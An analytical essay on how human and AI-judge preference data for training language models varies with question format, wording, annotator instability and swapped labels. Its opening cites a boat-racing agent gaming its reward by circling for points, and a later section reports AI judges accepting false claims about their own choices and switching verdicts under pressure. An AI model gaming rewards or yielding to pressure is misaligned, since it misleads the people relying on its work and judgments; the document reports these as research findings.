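Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, apply the theory of incomplete contracts to AI. They compare a contract with a reward function, the rule that scores an AI system's behavior during training. Both are attempts to specify in advance what someone wants, and both leave things out. For example, when OpenAI rewarded a system for scoring points in a boat-racing game, it learned to drive in circles hitting targets and never finished the race. Hadfield-Menell and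 Hadfield think such gaps are largely unavoidable, for many of the same reasons that contracts are incomplete.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield borrow another example, in which a developer trains a robot to carry boxes across an empty room. Later, a vase is placed in its path, and the robot knocks it over because its reward doesn't account for vases. A human worker would walk around the vase, even if the contract covered only boxes, because the worker knows that law and custom add an implied term about not breaking other people's property. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want AI systems to be able to fill gaps in the same way, by consulting the norms of the people around them. They don't recommend building in a fixed list of values, because the right answer varies. If the boxes contain medical equipment that injured people urgently need, perhaps nobody will care about the vase, unless it is sacred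 to the people who are injured.

This approach works best when a community already has a view. People have long dealt with other people's breakable belongings, so the worker has established norms to draw on. An AI system looking for a norm about writing to a son in his dead mother's voice might find general rules about honesty and kindness, but no agreement on how they apply.

Contracts sometimes leave such gaps on purpose so that a judge can fill them later with better information. An annotator who rates the letter similarly fills in a term that the developers could not have written in advance. But a judge has precedents to work from, must give reasons, and can be overruled on appeal, while the annotator has only half a minute and a scale from 1 to 7.

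## Scoring AI answers one at a time or comparing them in pairs

A developer who wants human judgments of AI answers can show annotators one answer and ask for a score, or show them two and ask which is better. If people valued each answer before anyone asked, both formats should usually produce the same ranking. Research on consumers and employers in the 1990s gave reasons to doubt that the two formats would agree.

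### Why a comparison can reverse a judgment

Christopher Hsee of the University of Chicago studied joint evaluation, in which people see the options side by side, and separate evaluation, in which each person sees only one. In one experiment from Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, 112 students imagined hiring a programmer to work in a computer language called KY. Some saw two candidates and others saw one. Everyone named the salary they would pay, and Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999), in *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*, give the averages:

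| Candidate | KY programs written | Grade average, out of 5 | Salary when seen together | Salary when seen alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More experienced | 70 | 3.0 | $33,200 | $26,800 |
| Better grades | 10 | 4.9 | $31,200 | $32,700 |

The gamblers who reversed their preferences had responded in two ways, by choosing and by pricing. Here the type of response was the same throughout, so the reversal must have come from whether people saw one candidate or two.

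Hsee explains this by arguing that some attributes are hard to evaluate without a comparison. The students knew that 4.9 was an excellent grade average but had little idea whether 70 programs was a lot. On a scale from 1 to 4, they rated how clear an idea they had at an average of 3.7 for grades and 2.1 for programs. Students who saw one candidate therefore judged mainly by grades, while those who saw both could tell that one had written seven times as many programs as the other.

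If this is right, telling people what counts as a good value should remove the reversal. Hsee tested this with 202 students and two CD players. One had less distortion (0.003 percent against 0.01 percent) but held five discs instead of 20. Students who saw both players offered more for the one with better sound ($228 against $204), while those who saw only one offered more for the 20-disc player ($256 against $212). Other students also learned that distortion in most players ranged from 0.002 to 0.012 percent. They offered more for the better sound whether they saw both players ($222 against $186) or only one ($222 against $177).

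That result fits the view that people derive specific valuations from more basic ones. The students apparently already cared about sound quality and only needed to know how to apply that concern to a number. But information about a range can have a very large effect. In another experiment, 294 students rated a university applicant from 0 to 10 on the basis of an unfamiliar exam. With no information about the exam, they gave an applicant with a score of 1,100 an average of 5.1 and one with a score of 1,400 an average of 5.8. When they knew that 1,100 was the worst score and 1,400 the best, the averages were 3.0 and 8.3.

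Exams and CD players have real ranges that a researcher can look up. For letters in a dead person's voice, a company would have to supply the range as well as the baseline. By choosing the range, it would partly decide how much a small difference in likeness should matter.

Comparing options sometimes corrects an obvious mistake. Hsee (1998) found that when people each saw only one set of dinnerware, they valued a set of 24 intact pieces more than a set with the same 24 pieces, seven more intact ones and a few broken ones. People who saw both sets preferred the larger one.

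Other cases are harder to judge. Hsee and colleagues describe an experiment by Max Bazerman and others on a dispute between neighbors. When people compared two settlements, 75 percent found $600 for themselves and $800 for the neighbor more acceptable than $500 each. When they rated the settlements one at a time, 71 percent rated the equal split higher. Comparing the settlements drew people's attention to the extra $100, while rating each one alone drew it to fairness, and a reasonable person might care about both.

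Annotators might also judge the letter in the dead woman's voice differently depending on whether they see it alone. Those who compare it with a plain note of condolence may be struck most by how much it sounds like her, while those who see only this letter may mostly notice that it is warm and well written. One reason to prefer separate evaluation is that her son would receive only one letter, but the developer has to decide which kind the chatbot should write, which is a reason to compare them.

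### The same answers, rated and ranked

*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) was the first systematic comparison of the two formats for training language models. Alpaca-7B, a small language model, wrote five answers to each of about 5,200 instructions. For 500 pairs of these answers, one group of 13 online workers rated the answers one at a time from 1 to 7, and another group of 13 chose the better answer in each pair or called them equal. Four workers judged each item. GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI model, did both tasks on a much larger set.

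Bansal and colleagues then turned the ratings into rankings. If one answer had a 5 and the other a 4, the first counted as the winner, and if both had a 5, they tied. They compared these results with the direct rankings, using the combined answers of three people for each pair:

| Result for a pair of answers | People, 500 pairs | GPT-3.5-Turbo, 42,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Same verdict in both formats | 40.6% | 42.0% |
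| A tie in one format, a winner in the other | 45.0% | 49.1% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% | 8.9% |

The formats therefore disagreed on 59.4 percent of pairs for people and 58 percent for the AI judge. (The paper's introduction gives these two figures the other way round.)

Most of these disagreements involve a tie, and a coarse scale produces ties even when someone has a consistent preference. Suppose an annotator thinks one answer deserves 5.6 and another 6.4. She has to give both a 6, but she picks the second when she sees them together. Bansal and colleagues would count that as an inconsistency. This problem was probably common, since about 80 percent of ratings were 5, 6 or 7. But when people named a winner in both formats, they named opposite winners about a third of the time.

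The agreement is still poor. The ratings and rankings matched on 40.6 percent of pairs, while unrelated ones with the same proportions of ties and wins would have matched on about 33 percent by chance.

Some of this disagreement must come from differences between people, because nobody did both tasks. Bansal and colleagues measured 62.7 percent agreement between one person's rankings and the majority of three others, giving half credit when only one side called a tie. By the same scoring, the agreement between ratings and rankings is 40.6 plus half of 45.0, or about 63 percent. Changing both the people and the format therefore produced no more disagreement than changing the people alone. The comparison is a little unfair because the combined answers of three people should be steadier than one person's, so the format may still have had some effect. A second group of people doing the same rankings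 in threes would have provided a proper baseline.

One model did both tasks, so differences between people cannot explain the AI judge's inconsistency. But some of its ties could come from the order of the answers, because Bansal and colleagues asked it about each pair in both orders and recorded a tie when its verdict changed.

In a third format, people saw two answers together and rated each from 1 to 7. This is close to Hsee's test, because the scale stays the same and only the number of answers shown changes. The side-by-side ratings disagreed with the separate ratings on 58 percent of 500 pairs. That is about as much as before, so switching from ratings to rankings does not seem to be the main cause of the disagreement. Ties and ordinary disagreement could account for much of this figure too.

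It is unclear what people noticed in one format and missed in the other. In one example, the people who ranked the answers preferred a dense answer to a dull one, while the people who rated them marked the dense answer down for ignoring part of the instructions. In another, the raters favored the denser answer and the rankers favored the more accurate one. Hsee's theory predicts a more consistent pattern, in which the qualities that are hardest to judge in a single answer matter more when answers are compared, but nobody in this study measured which qualities those were.

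### Training on one format and testing on the other

Bansal and colleagues next trained two reward models on GPT-3.5-Turbo's judgments, one on its ratings and one on its rankings. The ranking model used the Bradley–Terry formula and left out the 47 percent of pairs that the judge had called equal. This discarded useful evidence that the two answers in each of those pairs were worth about the same.

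The test of the reward models used 553 new instructions. Alpaca-7B generated 64 answers to each, and each reward model selected the one it scored highest. People then judged these picks against the answers of an older OpenAI model. When people ranked the answers, Alpaca's ordinary answers won 33.9 percent of the time, the ratings model's picks 39.2 percent and the ranking model's picks 45.1 percent. When people rated the answers instead, the ratings model's picks improved on the ordinary answers by 5 points and the ranking model's by 4.3.

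Each format therefore favored the reward model trained on it, but a lead of 0.7 points over 553 instructions could easily be due to chance. The ranking model's larger lead, almost six points, disappeared when people gave ratings. A company that trains and tests with comparisons could therefore measure an improvement that people reading the answers one at a time would not notice.

Later work suggests that people agree with one another somewhat more when they compare items than when they rate them. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) had five annotators judge the aesthetic quality of images by rating them on five levels or by comparing them in pairs. All five agreed on 42.4 percent of pairs but gave identical ratings to only 5.7 percent of images. Those figures exaggerate the difference, because a comparison had three possible answers and a rating had five. After the researchers converted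 the ratings into comparisons, agreement was 0.373 for direct comparisons and 0.306 for converted ratings, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Direct comparisons produced more agreement in 12 of 15 combinations of image category and aesthetic quality.

A comparison can also record how strong a preference is, which may help identify weak preferences. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated their choices after three days. They chose the same answer in 73.9 percent of the pairs where they had first called one answer "much" better, and in 58.6 percent of the pairs where they had called it "slightly" better. With only 75 pairs in total, the difference could be due to chance.

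### AI judges that choose a winner anyway

Developers increasingly use language models as judges in place of people. Researchers can vary the answers given to these judges in ways that would be expensive to test on human annotators, but the results are evidence about the models, not about human values.

Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, tested whether irrelevant features sway a judge more when it compares two answers or when it scores each one separately. They recorded which of two chatbot answers the judge preferred, then made the losing answer more assertive, wordier or more flattering and asked again. With four open models from the Llama and Qwen families as judges, the preference switched in about 35 percent of cases when the judge compared the answers and in about 9 percent when it scored them separately.

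In another test, the only task was to judge how well two answers followed formatting instructions. Both followed every instruction, so the correct verdict was a tie. Judges that scored the answers separately gave them equal scores 85 to 93 percent of the time. Judges that compared them called a tie only 2 to 7 percent of the time, although the prompt allowed ties.

Tripathi and colleagues conclude that separate scoring is more robust, but part of that robustness may come from the scale. If two answers both earn the top score, neither a more assertive tone nor a real but modest improvement can raise either score. Their results also raise the possibility that people agree more when comparing images because they share a bias.

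In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models, both now well behind the leading models, judge pairs of answers to 29 tasks. Each model compared each pair 50 times and scored each answer 50 times. The answers were deliberately close in quality, averaging 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10.

On average, the judge's verdict differed from its own most common verdict for that pair in 13.6 percent of comparisons. For one reasoning task, the figure was 56 percent, which could exceed half because a tie was a third option. The two answers' scores differed by an average of only 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other. When Yagubyan reworded the question without changing its meaning, the majority verdict changed in a quarter of the cases tested.

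Tasks varied widely around the average. On the typical task, only 4 to 6 percent of comparisons departed from the usual verdict, so the judges often consistently preferred one of two answers that they scored almost the same. They may have detected a real difference too small for the scale, or responded every time to something irrelevant. Either way, a reward model trained on these choices would learn a large gap between the answers, as it would for the letters with and without a typo.

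### Teaching people how to answer

Most researchers treat the question's effect on people's answers as a problem to remove, but Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tried to use it in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. An algorithm that learns from human choices has to assume some rule by which people make them. The researchers tried to get people to choose according to the assumed rule, rather than look for a rule that described their choices better.

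Their participants learned a game in which a vehicle crosses a grid. Each move costs a point, a coin earns a point, and reaching the goal earns 50. Participants then saw pairs of short paths from the same starting place and said which they preferred. The researchers considered two rules. Under the first, people prefer the path that has earned more points so far. Under the second, they prefer the path with the higher best possible final score:

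best possible final score = points earned on the path + most points still obtainable from where it ends

Suppose one path makes three moves, collects a coin and ends eight moves from the goal. Its score so far is −2, and it can still earn 50 − 8 = 42, for a best final score of 40. Another path makes three moves, collects nothing and ends four moves from the goal. Its score so far is −3, and it can still earn 46, for a best final score of 43. The first rule favors the path with the coin, and the second rule favors the other path.

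Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried three interventions. They displayed the relevant number beside each path, trained people to calculate it and choose by it, or changed only the wording of the question. To favor points so far, they asked, "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" To favor the final score, they asked which path reflected better decision-making. The control groups in these last two experiments simply said which path they preferred. In a follow-up to the training, people learned a rule in one game and then judged paths in a new game with different rewards. The table gives the share of choices that each rule predicted correctly:

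| Intervention | Rule | Control group | Influenced group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show the number | Points so far | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| Show the number | Best final score | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Train people | Points so far | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| Train people | Best final score | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Train people, then change the game | Points so far | 60.0% | 86.3% |
| Train people, then change the game | Best final score | 72.9% | 72.6% |
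| Reword the question | Points so far | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| Reword the question | Best final score | 69.9% | 68.7% |

Displaying the number and training people had large effects. Rewording the question had a smaller effect and clearly moved people only towards choosing by points so far, perhaps because they already tended to choose by the best final score. In a version of the game involving chance, one new wording significantly moved people towards a rule the researchers had not intended. In most of the experiments, the algorithm recovered the game's rewards more reliably from the influenced group's choices than from the control group's.

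The experiments that displayed the number had about 40 people in each group, but the others had nine or ten. Their significance tests treated each choice as separate evidence, although each person made up to 50 choices, so the tests overstate the certainty of the results for training and wording.

### When the belief changes and the value does not

People's answers can also change because they learn something about the AI. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, give the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one inland. The cliff road is better if the car drives perfectly and worse if it might slip. Someone choosing which road the car should learn to take therefore has to judge how well it will drive after training.

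In their experiment, some participants watched a simulated car drive well, some watched it drift across lanes and crash, and some watched neither. All then compared 15 pairs of videos of legal driving, each showing a faster car and a more cautious one. Those who had seen the crash chose the cautious driving more often than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). The effect size was a Cliff's delta of 0.31. This means that, for two people picked at random, one from each of these groups, the probability that the one who saw the crash chose cautious driving more often is 31 percentage points higher than the probability that the other did. Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video beforehand.

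Of the 259 people who took part, the analysis covered 46 per group and used only the answers they said they were extremely confident about. The videos could have affected who felt confident, so this filter may have changed the size of the effect.

The result is compatible with people having stable values before they were asked. Everyone may have wanted a car that arrives quickly and doesn't crash, and the video may have changed only their estimate of what this car could do. They would then have been judging different offers, like the survey respondents who doubted that the escort ships would work. Or the crash may have made safety seem more important. Showing some people a crash by an unrelated car would help separate these explanations, because it should bring safety to mind without changing what they believe about the car they are training.

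Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling annotators about an AI's limitations, and they used a simulation to examine how false beliefs about those limitations can affect results. When a simulated agent made random moves half the time, it scored an average of −7.36 if the simulated annotator knew this and −8.45 if the annotator assumed it made no random moves. But when the agent made random moves only a tenth of the time, assuming it made none led to better results than knowing the truth.

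### Does training express a preference or create one?

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues assume that each person has a hidden reward function, a fixed set of values for what can happen, and that their interventions change only how the person turns those values into answers. This assumption is safe in their game because they had just taught everyone what each move and coin was worth. They point out that answers to different questions can reflect different parts of the same values. Someone can think winning a lottery is better than losing it and still think buying a ticket is a bad decision. An algorithm that knows which question the person answered can learn from either answer.

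On the constructive view, training an annotator to judge the letter in the dead woman's voice would be quite different. Nobody has taught the annotator how much weight to give comfort, honesty and likeness, so a course on how to weigh them may supply the weights. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues themselves say that human judgments in RLHF are better understood as survey measurements than as observations of stable preferences.

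Their data partly support the worry. People trained to judge by points so far and people trained to judge by the best possible final score each followed their rule in about 75 percent of choices. But when asked how often they agreed with the rule, on a scale from 1 to 7, the first group averaged 4.2 and the second 6.3. People will evidently answer by a rule they only half accept. The trained groups also answered a different question from the original one. Those trained on final scores, for example, had to say which path had the highest possible final score, so their answers may show only that they could follow instructions.

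The first rule's success in the new game also doesn't show whether people had learned a better way to express their values or picked up a new way of valuing things, because they would carry either one over to a new game.

A more informative experiment would train two groups to judge the same letters by different rules. One group would compare how much comfort the letters give on first reading, and the other how good a decision it was to send them. Researchers would then estimate from the answers how much weight each group gives honesty relative to comfort, allowing for the rule it had learned. If training affects only how people express their preferences, the two estimates should match. A mismatch could also arise because the researchers had misunderstood how people apply the rules, so it would make sense to try the method first in a game where everyone knows the true rewards.

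Researchers could also record people's free choices before the training and again some weeks later, without mentioning any rule. If training helps people express what they already value, those who began with different views should still differ afterwards, and each person's choices should be more consistent. If training creates the preference, people should move towards whichever rule they learned, and those who had the weakest views at the start should move furthest. Some might move because the training gave them a good reason they had overlooked. To identify these people, the researchers could present the best case against the rule and see who still accepts the rule.

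## Asking annotators again, in other words, or with their choice swapped

In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse reported that when interviewers asked people the same political questions months apart, their first answers on several issues poorly predicted their second. Converse took this to mean that many people had no opinion and had answered more or less at random. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes. People give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Ghafouri and colleagues note that survey results can change dramatically when "I don't know" is an option.

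People who do have opinions can also give unstable answers. Suppose a yes-or-no question divides the public evenly, and 75 percent of people give the same answer in two interviews. This result fits at least two different populations, and two interviews aren't enough to distinguish them. In one, half the people have a firm opinion and half answer at random, so half of the random group repeat their answer by luck (50 + 25 = 75). In the other, everyone has an opinion but misreports it about 15 percent of the time, through haste or misreading (0.85² + 0.15² is about 0.75).

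Ghafouri's team thinks Converse's problem also affects reinforcement learning from human feedback. Annotators have to give a score whether or not they have a view, and companies rarely ask anyone to score the same thing twice. The team therefore searched two published datasets for people who had, in effect, answered the same question more than once.

### One answer, two scores

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, had 1,500 people hold about 8,000 conversations with 21 language models on topics of their own choosing. People scored each answer by moving a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The computer recorded a number from 1 to 100 but hid it in case it anchored later scores. Li, Mire and colleagues (2026), in *PluriHarms*, had 100 people rate the harmfulness of 150 requests to an AI from 0 to 100.

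Ghafouri and colleagues used software that estimates how close two texts are in meaning to find pairs of similar items scored by the same person. They called a pair inconsistent if its scores differed by at least 15 points, roughly one standard deviation of such differences. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (19.9 percent) were inconsistent, and in PluriHarms, 240 of 673 (35.7 percent) were.

People may have had good reasons for many of the differences in these counts. Of the 136 PRISM pairs, 135 had identical prompts, but only 65 also had identical answers. The PluriHarms scores came from just seven pairs of requests, and the researchers judged one request more harmful than the other in four of those pairs. About 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" scores came from people who had rated the more harmful request more than 15 points higher, as the researchers expected.

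The paper also states that the typical PRISM participant was inconsistent on 56.4 percent of similar pairs, which is hard to reconcile with the overall figure of 19.9 percent. The higher figure seems to come from a pool of about 44,000 pairs described in an appendix. When the researchers varied how similar two items had to be, the rate of inconsistency stayed between 54 and 55 percent, even for the closest possible matches. If people were responding to the content, closer matches should have had closer scores. The most likely explanation is that the pairs in this pool were matched on their prompts but not on their answers. Each opening prompt in PRISM received up to four answers from different models, and anyone would score a good answer and a bad one differently.

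The strictest comparison left 44 cases in which one person had given the same answer, from the same model and to the same prompt, scores at least 15 points apart. The average gap was 35 points. The researchers sorted these cases by what they thought had gone wrong:

| Classification | Cases | Average gap | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | 36.5 | A polite reply to "Hello", scored 10, 50 and 100 |
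| Constructed preference | 14 | 33.1 | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 |
| Confusion or carelessness | 4 | 31.0 | An answer that only repeated the user's words, scored 47 and 1 |
| Real but unsettled preference | 1 | 22.0 | An answer agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person, scored 63 and 85 |

Scores can be unstable even when the kind of outcome is familiar. In 26 of the 44 cases, the content was a social formula, such as a greeting or thanks, or a question of fact. People can lack a valuation of something because it is too trivial to have a view about, or because they have never met anything like it. If the annotator gave the letter in the dead woman's voice a 5 today and a 2 next month, that alone would not show that the letter's novelty caused the change.

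The 44 cases also don't show how common such instability is. The researchers picked them because the scores differed, and didn't report how often people gave identical answers similar scores. They acknowledge that they can't estimate how common non-attitudes are among consistent answers. The classification is also their own interpretation. For example, they called the greeting a non-attitude because they could think of no preference that would explain the scores. They cite the close link between content type and classification as support for their categories, but they had classified the cases partly by content type.

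The way PRISM collected its scores suggests other explanations. After the opening prompt, people scored answers from several models side by side. Someone who used the slider to rank those answers could reasonably score the same standard greeting high beside three worse answers and low beside three better ones. Later in a conversation, people scored two answers from the same model, which could be identical. So some of the 44 cases may be two copies of an answer scored on the same screen rather than on separate occasions. Four of the nine published examples include a score of exactly 50. If the slider started in the middle, some people may not have moved it.

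### Two requests to sabotage a reactor

PluriHarms contained no exact repeats, so Ghafouri and colleagues used it to test whether wording matters. They judged that three of the seven pairs made the same request in different words:

| Subject of both requests | Average harm scores | People whose two scores differed by more than 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5.0% |
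| Finding security weaknesses in an app | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24.2% |

In the most extreme case, one person gave the two reactor requests scores of 100 and 0. One request was for instructions to override the reactor's controls while ignoring alarms, and the other was for instructions to raise its power while suppressing the automatic shutdown. Someone who understood either request would be unlikely to think it harmless.

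But the requests may not have been equivalent. For their dataset, Li and colleagues had a language model write each of several thousand requests in 11 versions that ranged from harmless to clearly harmful, and kept at most two versions of each. The most similar pairs are therefore probably versions that the model wrote to differ in harm. One researcher on Ghafouri's team decided which pairs were equivalent. Wording could have caused the 15-point gap between the reactor averages, or people could have noticed that only one of the requests mentioned a rapid surge.

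More than a fifth of people changed their score for the app requests by over 30 points between the two wordings, yet the averages were almost the same, so changes in opposite directions must have largely cancelled out. A reward model trained on the average score for each request would have learned nearly the same thing from either wording. In the disease problem, by contrast, the wording moved most of the people it affected in the same direction.

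### Which verdicts flip

The paper's most striking claim is that removing inconsistent annotators reverses the majority's verdict on whether a request is harmful for 18.6 percent of requests. This claim uses a different measure of inconsistency, based on the spread of a person's scores within a theme such as privacy or self-harm:

inconsistency ratio = variance of the person's scores within the theme / average variance of equally large random sets of the same person's scores

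A ratio near 1 means the person's scores vary about as much within the theme as across all requests. The researchers read this as a sign of weak or absent preferences. But the requests within a theme also differ in how harmful they are. Suppose Dana scores five requests about privacy at 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 because they range from innocent to appalling, while Eli gives all five an 80. If random sets of each person's scores have an average variance of 800, Dana's ratio is 1 and Eli's is 0. By this measure, Eli has the more genuine preferences, though Dana may have read the requests more carefully.

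The half of the raters with lower ratios gave harm scores that were 13.2 points higher on average, so leaving out the half with higher ratios, the more "inconsistent" raters, would raise the overall average by about 6.6 points. To see how this affected verdicts, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters and counted a request as harmful if most of them scored it above 50. Compared with drawing from everyone, the verdict changed for 17 of the 150 requests when they drew only from the half with lower ratios, and for 11 when they drew only from the other half.

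Seventeen requests are 11.3 percent of the total. The published 18.6 percent seems to come from adding the 17 and the 11, although the 11 came from removing the more consistent people. Even the lower figure lacks a baseline, because the researchers did not report what happens after removing a random half of the raters. Li and colleagues had deliberately filled their dataset with borderline requests, whose verdicts might flip after any change of raters. The result is good evidence that verdicts on borderline requests depend on who rates them. It doesn't identify which raters had real preferences, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing the others would produce a better reward model.

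### Noise, carelessness or no opinion

Someone who believes in stable preferences can treat all of this as noise. Statistical models can already give each annotator and each item its own error rate, and might account for the remaining inconsistencies. Ghafouri's team replies that a single noise model would hide differences that call for different remedies. A developer should discard an answer from someone with no opinion, but should improve the question if the answer depends on its wording. The team adds that the errors are skewed, because less consistent raters see less harm.

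The argument about remedies is sound whatever the numbers are, but the argument about asymmetry is weaker because it relies on the ratio that penalizes Dana. In the direct test of wording, two of the three pairs had nearly equal averages, and ordinary noise would produce differences that small.

Carelessness is a simpler explanation. The researchers reply that people who passed attention checks and were consistent on clear-cut items still contradicted themselves on others. Their table of equivalent pairs supports this. Someone who moved the slider without reading would be as erratic about Goldman Sachs as about the reactor, but only 5 percent of people rated the two Goldman Sachs requests more than 30 points apart. The extra inconsistency on the other pairs must be related to what those requests asked. Perhaps people had no settled view of them, or perhaps technical requests are harder to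 read. Screening out unreliable people in advance would not help much either, since age, education, politics and personality barely predicted a rater's inconsistency ratio.

### Annotators who repeat themselves

Annotation companies could measure stability by repeating some items during ordinary work. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5 to 8 percent of items, with at least 20 others in between. On a job that costs $5,000, repeating 5 percent would add $250. Several studies from late 2026 included small tests of this kind, with less alarming results than the scores of 10, 50 and 100 given to the greeting.

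In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten people compared answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories and chose again after three days. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 pairs, or 68 percent, and were more consistent when they had first called it "much" better than when they had called it "slightly" better. Leaving ties aside, one would expect 68 percent if everyone leaned towards one answer and picked it four times in five (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68), or if 36 percent of the choices were completely firm and the other 64 percent were coin tosses. The researchers tested their reward model only on the "much better" pairs, which gives a cleaner test but leaves out the close calls, where it is most doubtful that people had a preference before they were asked.

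In *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026), representatives of three disability organizations, two in Kenya and one in the United States, rated AI-generated pictures of people like their members from 1 to 5. One representative rated some of the pictures again six months later. The two sets of ratings had a weighted kappa of 0.54, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, and most changes were by one point. The researchers think the rater's judgment had become more refined. In several cases the rating fell because the rater now noticed a mistake, such as a blindfold on a blind person or a cane that made no sense in the scene.

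That is a plausible reading of those pictures, but anyone who rates a picture lower the second time can usually find a flaw to point to. The agreement was also only moderate, even though the representatives had spent months working out with their communities how they wanted to be shown. They struggled to say which of two bad pictures was worse when one made a disabled person look childish and the other left out the disability. They seem to have had firm views about each fault but no view about how the faults compared.

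The steadiest annotators were the eight in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026). They rated how similar two AI answers were on a five-point scale, and later in the session each of them rated three pairs again with the answers in reverse order. Of the 24 repeated ratings on each measure, 16 were identical for overall similarity, 18 for form and 19 for meaning, and none moved by more than one point. But judging whether two texts are alike is closer to reporting a fact than to expressing a preference, and some annotators may have remembered their earlier ratings.

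Two annotators' ratings of overall similarity were within a point of each other 78 percent of the time, whereas the same annotator's repeated ratings were always that close. Each annotator seems to have had a consistent way of reading the question that others did not entirely share. Repeating items with the same annotator would never reveal this difference, just as it would not reveal that an annotator always takes "helpful" to mean "informative".

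Averages can be very stable even if individuals are not. *LLMAdBench* (2026) collected people's preferences between chatbot answers containing advertisements, repeatedly split the judgments into random halves, and estimated the preferences from each half. The two sets of estimates correlated at 0.966 when the advertisements had no label and 0.975 when they did. Such figures don't require much stability from anyone. If r is the correlation between two individuals' scores, the averages of two groups of n people should correlate at

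n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

With r at 0.3 and 100 people in each group, the formula gives 30 / 30.7, or about 0.98. A developer who needs only the average can therefore get a reliable one even when individual annotators are unreliable. But the average would be just as reproducible if the annotators' agreement came from a shared liking for long answers, so its reproducibility is not evidence that anyone valued the answers beforehand.

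### Defending an answer one rejected

In 2005, Petter Johansson and colleagues had people choose between pairs of faces, then secretly switched some of the choices and asked people to explain them. People noticed only 13 percent of the switches at the time, and confidently explained choices they had never made. Psychologists call this choice blindness. In a later experiment on moral attitudes, people noticed between a third and a half of the reversals of their answers.

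Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tried this with annotation. Fifty online workers each read 20 pairs of short AI answers from a public dataset and picked the better one in each pair. For ten of the pairs, they then saw a new page that presented one answer as the one they had selected, and they had to explain why. In four of those ten, it was the answer they had rejected. Workers objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9 percent, and 39 of the 50 workers objected to none.

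Wu had language models sort the explanations by which answer they seemed to describe, then checked the results by hand:

| What the worker wrote | Swaps | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Said this was not the answer they had chosen | 18 | 9.0% |
| Gave reasons that fit the answer they had chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| Gave reasons that fit the answer they had rejected | 42 | 21.0% |
| Wrote something too vague to trace | 71 | 35.5% |

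One worker had picked an answer explaining why people connect Lucifer with the planet Venus. When it was swapped for the other answer, which mistakenly called Lucifer a planet, the worker praised that answer as specific and accurate. Choice blindness is famous for invented reasons like these, but they account for only about a fifth of the swaps. In a third of the swaps, people missed the change but apparently remembered why they had made their original choice, and wrote that down without taking in the text on the screen.

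Nine workers who had never objected described the swap in a questionnaire at the end. They may have taken it for a glitch, or thought complaining was not worth the trouble. So 91 percent is the share of swaps that people let pass, and the share they failed to notice must be somewhat lower.

Using AI judges instead would not avoid the problem, at least with the 15 models Wu tested, all of which are now well behind the leading ones. Wu asked each model to choose between two answers, then calmly told it that it had chosen the other one. Nine models almost always corrected the error, while six accepted it between 4 and 33 percent of the time. DeepSeek-R1 accepted 1.5 percent of the false statements when it had written out its reasons beforehand and 51.7 percent when it had not. In another condition, Wu stated the model's choice correctly but called the other answer much better and urged the model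 to reconsider. The median model then switched 91 percent of the time.

### What swapped labels do to a reward model

Wu also measured how much wrong labels would harm reward models. The public dataset includes 160,800 pairs of answers for training, each with a label showing which one an annotator preferred. Wu swapped between 10 and 50 percent of the labels at random, trained reward models on the altered data, and tested them on pairs with their original labels.

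The usual test of a reward model is how often it gives the preferred answer the higher score. For the smaller of two models, this accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points when Wu swapped 10 percent of the labels and by 4.5 points at 30 percent. The average gap between the scores shrank much faster, halving when Wu had swapped 16.3 percent of the labels for the smaller model and 32.6 percent for the larger one.

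The Bradley–Terry formula explains why. If annotators prefer A to B at a rate p and someone swaps a share s of the labels at random, the recorded rate becomes p(1 − s) + (1 − p)s. For a pair in which 90 percent prefer A:

| Labels swapped | Recorded preference for A | Gap between the scores |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 2.20 |
| 10% | 82% | 1.52 |
| 30% | 66% | 0.66 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 |

Answer A stays ahead until half of the labels are wrong, so a test of only which answer is ahead barely detects the effect of wrong labels. But training a chatbot depends on the size of the gaps between answers as well as their order.

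Swapping labels can also simulate non-attitudes. A random guess matches the original label half the time, so replacing 60 percent of the labels with guesses has the same effect as swapping 30 percent. By this conversion, the smaller model's gap halved when about a third of the labels were guesses, and the larger model's gap halved when about two-thirds were. Reward models can evidently learn something even when many of the answers are non-attitudes, provided the guesses are random.

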